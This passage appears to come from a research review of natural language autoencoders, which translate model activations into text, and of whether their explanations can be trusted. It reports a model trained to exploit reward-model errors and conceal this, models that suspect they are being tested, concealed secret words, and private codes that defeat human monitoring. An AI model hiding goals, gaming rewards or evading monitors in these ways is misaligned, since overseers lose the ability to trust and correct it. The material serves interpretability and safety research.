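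The researchers varied the model's suspected belief that it was being tested in three ways. First, they compared tests with real use. More than 5 percent of transcripts counted as suspicious on 10 of 16 tests, and on seven of those ten the model never voiced a suspicion. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), a summary for general readers, gives a rate of 26 percent on a well-known set of programming problems and less than 1 percent in ordinary conversations on Claude.ai. Second, they steered the model toward or away from the idea of being tested, which raised or lowered the rate to match. Third, they rewrote test prompts to look more realistic. The rate fell or stayed the same on all 11 tests, although several of the differences were within the noise.

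These results show that the explanations track something that differs between tests and real use. Šekrst and Geld object that this difference could be the artificial style of the prompts rather than a belief about being tested, since both would change in the same direction. The measure also missed suspicions in a test of whether Opus 4.6 would resort to blackmail, where the model voiced suspicion more often than the explanations mentioned it.

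The audit had a known answer because other researchers had trained the model, a version of Haiku 3.5, to exploit the errors of reward models, which score responses during training, and to hide this. It had learned about these supposed errors from documents describing an invented Oxford study, so it did things like put chocolate in recipes. An automated auditor succeeded if it found the motive behind such habits. Without access to the training data, the auditor succeeded in 12 to 15 percent of runs with an NLA and in less than 3 percent without one, even when it had other tools for reading activations.

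The NLA's training text did not include the documents about the Oxford study, but both of its parts began as copies of the misaligned model. So when an explanation named the study, that information could have come from the verbalizer's own weights instead of the activation. This weakens the result as evidence about the activation, though it may not matter for an audit, since either source reveals what the model learned. The researchers had also extended the grading rules to give more credit to evidence from the model's internals, because they found that the earlier rules gave it too little.

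### Invented details

NLA explanations often contain false claims about the text. In an example from Anthropic, an explanation quoted the phrase "Wearing my white jacket", which appeared nowhere in the text. Another explanation, for a passage about Korean historical records, named a particular chronicle that the passage didn't mention. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that claims about a text's theme were more often right than claims about details, and that most false claims were at least related to the subject.

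They also deleted claims one at a time. Deleting a true claim hurt the reconstruction more than deleting a false one, yet the rate of false claims stayed roughly constant during training. Among false claims, deleting one related to the text did more harm than deleting an unrelated one. Šekrst and Geld conclude that the score rewards closeness to the subject instead of truth. A false claim on the right topic can improve the reconstruction, much as a text-embedding model can miss a plausible error.

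Fraser-Taliente and colleagues recommend reading explanations for their themes and giving more weight to claims that recur at neighboring tokens, because these claims were more often true.

### Flipping claims one at a time

Dingeto (2026), in *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, measured how much the reconstruction depends on each specific claim, using the NLA that Anthropic had released for Qwen2.5-7B. The score is a cosine computed after centering the vectors and then corrected for chance. The chance level, or floor, is the mismatched-pair baseline for reconstructions and activations:

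corrected score = (cosine − floor) / (1 − floor)

For example, a cosine of 0.92 with a floor of 0.5 would give a corrected score of 0.42 / 0.5 = 0.84. The measured floor was −0.001, so centering had already removed nearly all of the chance similarity. The explanations' corrected scores averaged 0.84.

Dingeto then took 1,517 specific claims from explanations of web text. For each one, a language model changed only that claim to a false alternative, and Dingeto recomputed the score. A claim mattered if the score dropped by more than a chosen amount:

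| Drop in score | Share of claims with a larger drop |
|---|---|
| 0.02 | 4.2% |
| 0.05 | 2.1% |
| 0.10 | 1.6% |

At the middle threshold, only about 32 of the 1,517 claims mattered. The model that edited the claims for the table made valid edits 99 percent of the time. Another model that Dingeto tried changed only the intended claim in 68 percent of cases. It often rewrote the surrounding words too, which inflated the share of claims that seemed to matter about sevenfold.

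Dingeto treats the 2 percent as a lower bound because the test is insensitive. In a control using a topic known to be in the activation, reconstruction detected the topic only 28 percent of the time. If the test missed flipped claims equally often, the true share would be about 7.5 percent, although the two tests aren't directly comparable. Repetition could also hide a claim's influence. In the rabbit example, changing one mention of "rabbit" would have left the others in place.

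Larger changes to the explanation show what the score does depend on:

| Change to the explanation | Corrected score |
|---|---|
| None | 0.84 |
| Paraphrase | 0.75 |
| Grammatical words masked | 0.72 |
| Synonyms substituted | 0.70 |
| Words shuffled | 0.32 |
| Content words masked | 0.04 |

The explanation could lose almost any single claim without much effect on the score, but the score collapsed when all the content words were removed. Together, those words convey the gist of the text, which is enough for a good reconstruction. The activation may contain little more than the gist. Linear probes on single activations scored about 6 percent for specific facts and 18 percent for the gist, where 0 is chance and 100 percent is perfect. If an explanation includes many details, most of them may therefore have to be made up.

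### Private codes

A false claim can also improve the reconstruction. If a verbalizer always writes "market" for stories set in a forest, the reconstructor it trains with can learn to turn "market" into the vector for a forest. The reconstruction is then accurate even though the explanation is wrong. Dingeto calls such wording a private code.

To look for codes, Dingeto trained small language models on stories made from a template, so that the truth of every claim was known. The activation came from a point after the story had given the name, place and object but before it gave the activity and the ending. One explanation had a score of 0.94:

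| | Story | Explanation | Drop in score after a flip |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name | Mia | Mia | 0.01 |
| Place | forest | market | 0.10 |
| Object | compass | mirror | 0.11 |
| Activity | juggle | paint | 0.14 |
| Ending | bead | shell | 0.00 |

The reconstruction depended on three false words and hardly on the one true word. "Paint" can't be a distorted description of the activity, because the story had not yet mentioned it. Codes appeared in all five standard training runs.

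Dingeto exposed the codes with an independent reconstructor that had never trained on this verbalizer's explanations. In the parts of the story with codes, the share of claims that affected the reconstruction fell from 53–89 percent to 8–23 percent. True claims still helped the reconstruction. If the independent reconstructor had simply been worse, it should have lost that benefit too.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had also checked for hidden codes by paraphrasing explanations, shuffling their passages and translating them into French. The variance explained fell only slightly. This is good evidence against codes in word choice or order, but it can't rule out a code in which "market" stands for a forest, because a French translation would still describe a market.

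Denamganaï (2026), in *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders*, proves that no reconstruction score can rule out explanations whose words mean one thing to the reconstructor and another to a person. Suppose we swap "cat" and "dog" in every explanation and have the reconstructor swap them back before reconstructing the activation. The reconstructions and their scores would stay the same, but a person would read claims about cats as claims about dogs.

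Denamganaï also tried outside reconstructors on two of Anthropic's released NLAs. For Qwen2.5-7B, the outside reconstructor did no worse than the NLA's own. For Gemma-3-12B, the NLA's own reconstructor did better in some tests, which suggests a partly private convention. Codes as strong as those in Dingeto's small models may therefore be uncommon in larger ones, but two NLAs are too few to tell.

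### True accounts and near misses

Even without private codes, an explanation may be too vague to distinguish a true account from a similar false one. For about 95 conversations per model, Denamganaï had a language model write a short true account of each conversation and several false versions with one or two claims changed, such as "copyright" instead of "trademark". Different judges then ranked the accounts. Denamganaï scored the rankings on a scale where 0 is the result with shuffled evidence and 100 percent is a perfect ranking.

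Scores for matching an explanation to the right conversation were 58 to 74 percent for Qwen2.5-7B. When the wrong options closely resembled the right one, a language model judge that read the explanations scored 12 percent for Qwen2.5-7B and about 25 percent for Gemma-3-12B. The same judge scored 92 to 100 percent when it read the conversations instead. The explanations thus identified the conversation fairly well but contained little of the detail needed to rule out similar options.

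Anyone who has the conversation can check such details without an NLA. An NLA would be more valuable for facts that the conversation doesn't settle, so Denamganaï also tested whether the explanations revealed if a hint in the prompt had caused the model's answer to a multiple-choice question. Running the model again without the hint showed whether it had. A linear probe could predict this from the activation, but the explanations never mentioned the hint, and judges who read them recovered little of this information.

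### Better reconstructions with less reliable claims

Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, retrained NLAs for three open models and evaluated them throughout training. As the variance explained rose, so did an index that combines unsupported claims with writing defects, with correlations of 0.78, 0.90 and 0.96. The index rose partly because the writing got worse, which Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had also observed. The share of unsupported claims also rose, whereas they had found a roughly constant rate for Claude models.

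For the four NLAs that Anthropic had released for open models, the text contradicted or did not support 76 to 93 percent of the claims in the explanations. The judge compared claims only with the text, so it may have counted some true claims about the model's predictions as unsupported. The explanations were still informative enough that a language model given only an explanation could pick the text's real continuation from ten candidates at least 96 percent of the time.

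Lek and colleagues also found that squared distance can fail to reward a correct and informative explanation. Suppose an activation is equally likely to be (1, 0), (−1, 0), (0, 1) or (0, −1), and an explanation correctly describes it as horizontal. This rules out half the possibilities but doesn't improve the expected score. If the reconstructor guesses (1, 0), the possible squared distances are 0 and 4 with the explanation, and 0, 4, 2 and 2 without it, so the average is 2 in both cases.

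Their alternative, Flow-NLA, adds random noise to the activation and has the reconstructor use the explanation to remove it. For example, if the noisy vector lies halfway between (1, 0) and (0, 1), the explanation "the activation is horizontal" earns a reward because it lets the reconstructor identify (1, 0) as the original.

| Model | Unsupported claims, standard NLA | Unsupported claims, Flow-NLA | Accuracy, standard NLA | Accuracy, Flow-NLA |
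|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 83.7% | 71.9% | 79.7% | 80.3% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 77.8% | 60.8% | 84.2% | 83.8% |
| Apertus-v1.5-8B | 81.3% | 72.8% | 77.5% | 78.4% |

The accuracy columns show how well a language model could answer questions about the text from the explanation alone. Flow-NLA reduced unsupported claims with almost no loss of accuracy, but most claims were still unsupported.

To reduce false claims, Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, gave activations from 28 layers and a summary of earlier positions to the verbalizer for Qwen3-8B, and rewarded it for verifiably true claims during the last 50 training steps. The share of accurate claims rose substantially. Using such a reward throughout training had made the explanations vague and hedged.

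They also found that training longer for reconstruction can make explanations less useful. Results on all their tests improved during the first 100 steps. After that, the reconstructions kept improving, but the explanations became less informative about how Qwen3-8B solved math problems and about when a text was written.

Dingeto instead changed the target model, training small classifiers alongside it to keep chosen facts readable in its activations. In the template stories, new verbalizers then reported those facts almost perfectly, and the codes disappeared. In Pythia-160M, a small pretrained language model, the share of true statements about the chosen words rose from 6 percent to about 45 percent. Because this method requires training the target model, researchers can't use it to examine a finished one.

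### A source of hypotheses

The best argument for NLAs is that their explanations have led researchers to facts they could confirm in other ways. Early versions of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian. The explanations mentioned Russian long before the model wrote any, and before the prompt contained an obvious clue. This theme was enough to make Fraser-Taliente and colleagues suspect faulty training data, and they later found examples in which someone had translated the prompt into English but left the response in the original language.

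Explanations can also contain information that the target model doesn't give when asked. Bazzani and Mossing had Qwen3-8B guess a writer's age or native language, or when a book was written. For almost all of 32 ways of asking, it was more accurate when it read NLA explanations of a few activations than when it read the text itself. Claude Opus 4.8 did much better than Qwen3-8B from the text alone, so the advantage of reading explanations may shrink with more capable models.

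In *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*, Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026) provide evidence that the verbalizer responds to directions in the activation. They combined activations as in the well-known analogy

king − man + woman ≈ queen

and had NLAs for four models describe the result. At the best position, 80 to 87 percent of the explanations contained the target word, and almost none mentioned the subtracted one. The result held when the activation for the third word alone never produced the target. No single text had produced these vectors, so the verbalizers could not simply have recognized a familiar passage.

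Blasi Núñez and colleagues also applied the NLAs to differences between a model's activations before and after further training. This method recovered most of the secret words that the models had learned to conceal. For models made broadly misaligned by training on harmful advice, the NLA averaged 2.67 on a five-point scale, compared with 3.18 and 3.55 for two other activation-based methods and 1.80 for an investigator who could only question the models. The NLA explanations usually opened with the text's genre and format, and the harmful subject appeared only in passing.

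Šekrst and Geld accept that NLAs can generate hypotheses but argue that this helps least in the cases that matter most. Researchers can confirm a theory about a model's answers in Russian by searching the training data. When a real model has a hidden goal, they have no planted answer to check the explanation against, and a good reconstruction can't replace one. In Šekrst and Geld's example, an explanation says that a state responding to "sorry" and "unfortunately" is the model deciding to soften bad news. Naming those words may be enough to identify the state, so an explanation that gave a false purpose could score just as well.

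The objection is a strong reason not to treat an explanation as proof that a model misbehaved, or the absence of a suspicious explanation as proof that it didn't. It is a weaker reason not to use explanations to choose experiments, because researchers can test some claims about causes by changing the prompt or the activation. So far, NLAs have done poorly on such claims. Bazzani and Mossing found no improvement after the first 100 training steps in detecting whether a hint had misled Qwen3-8B. They also cite a study in which NLAs were no better than the transcript alone for predicting whether an edit to a prompt would change a model's behavior. They suggest that activations may contain little of this information. But Denamganaï's probe found the effect of a hint in two other models, so at least some of the failure probably comes from the verbalizers.
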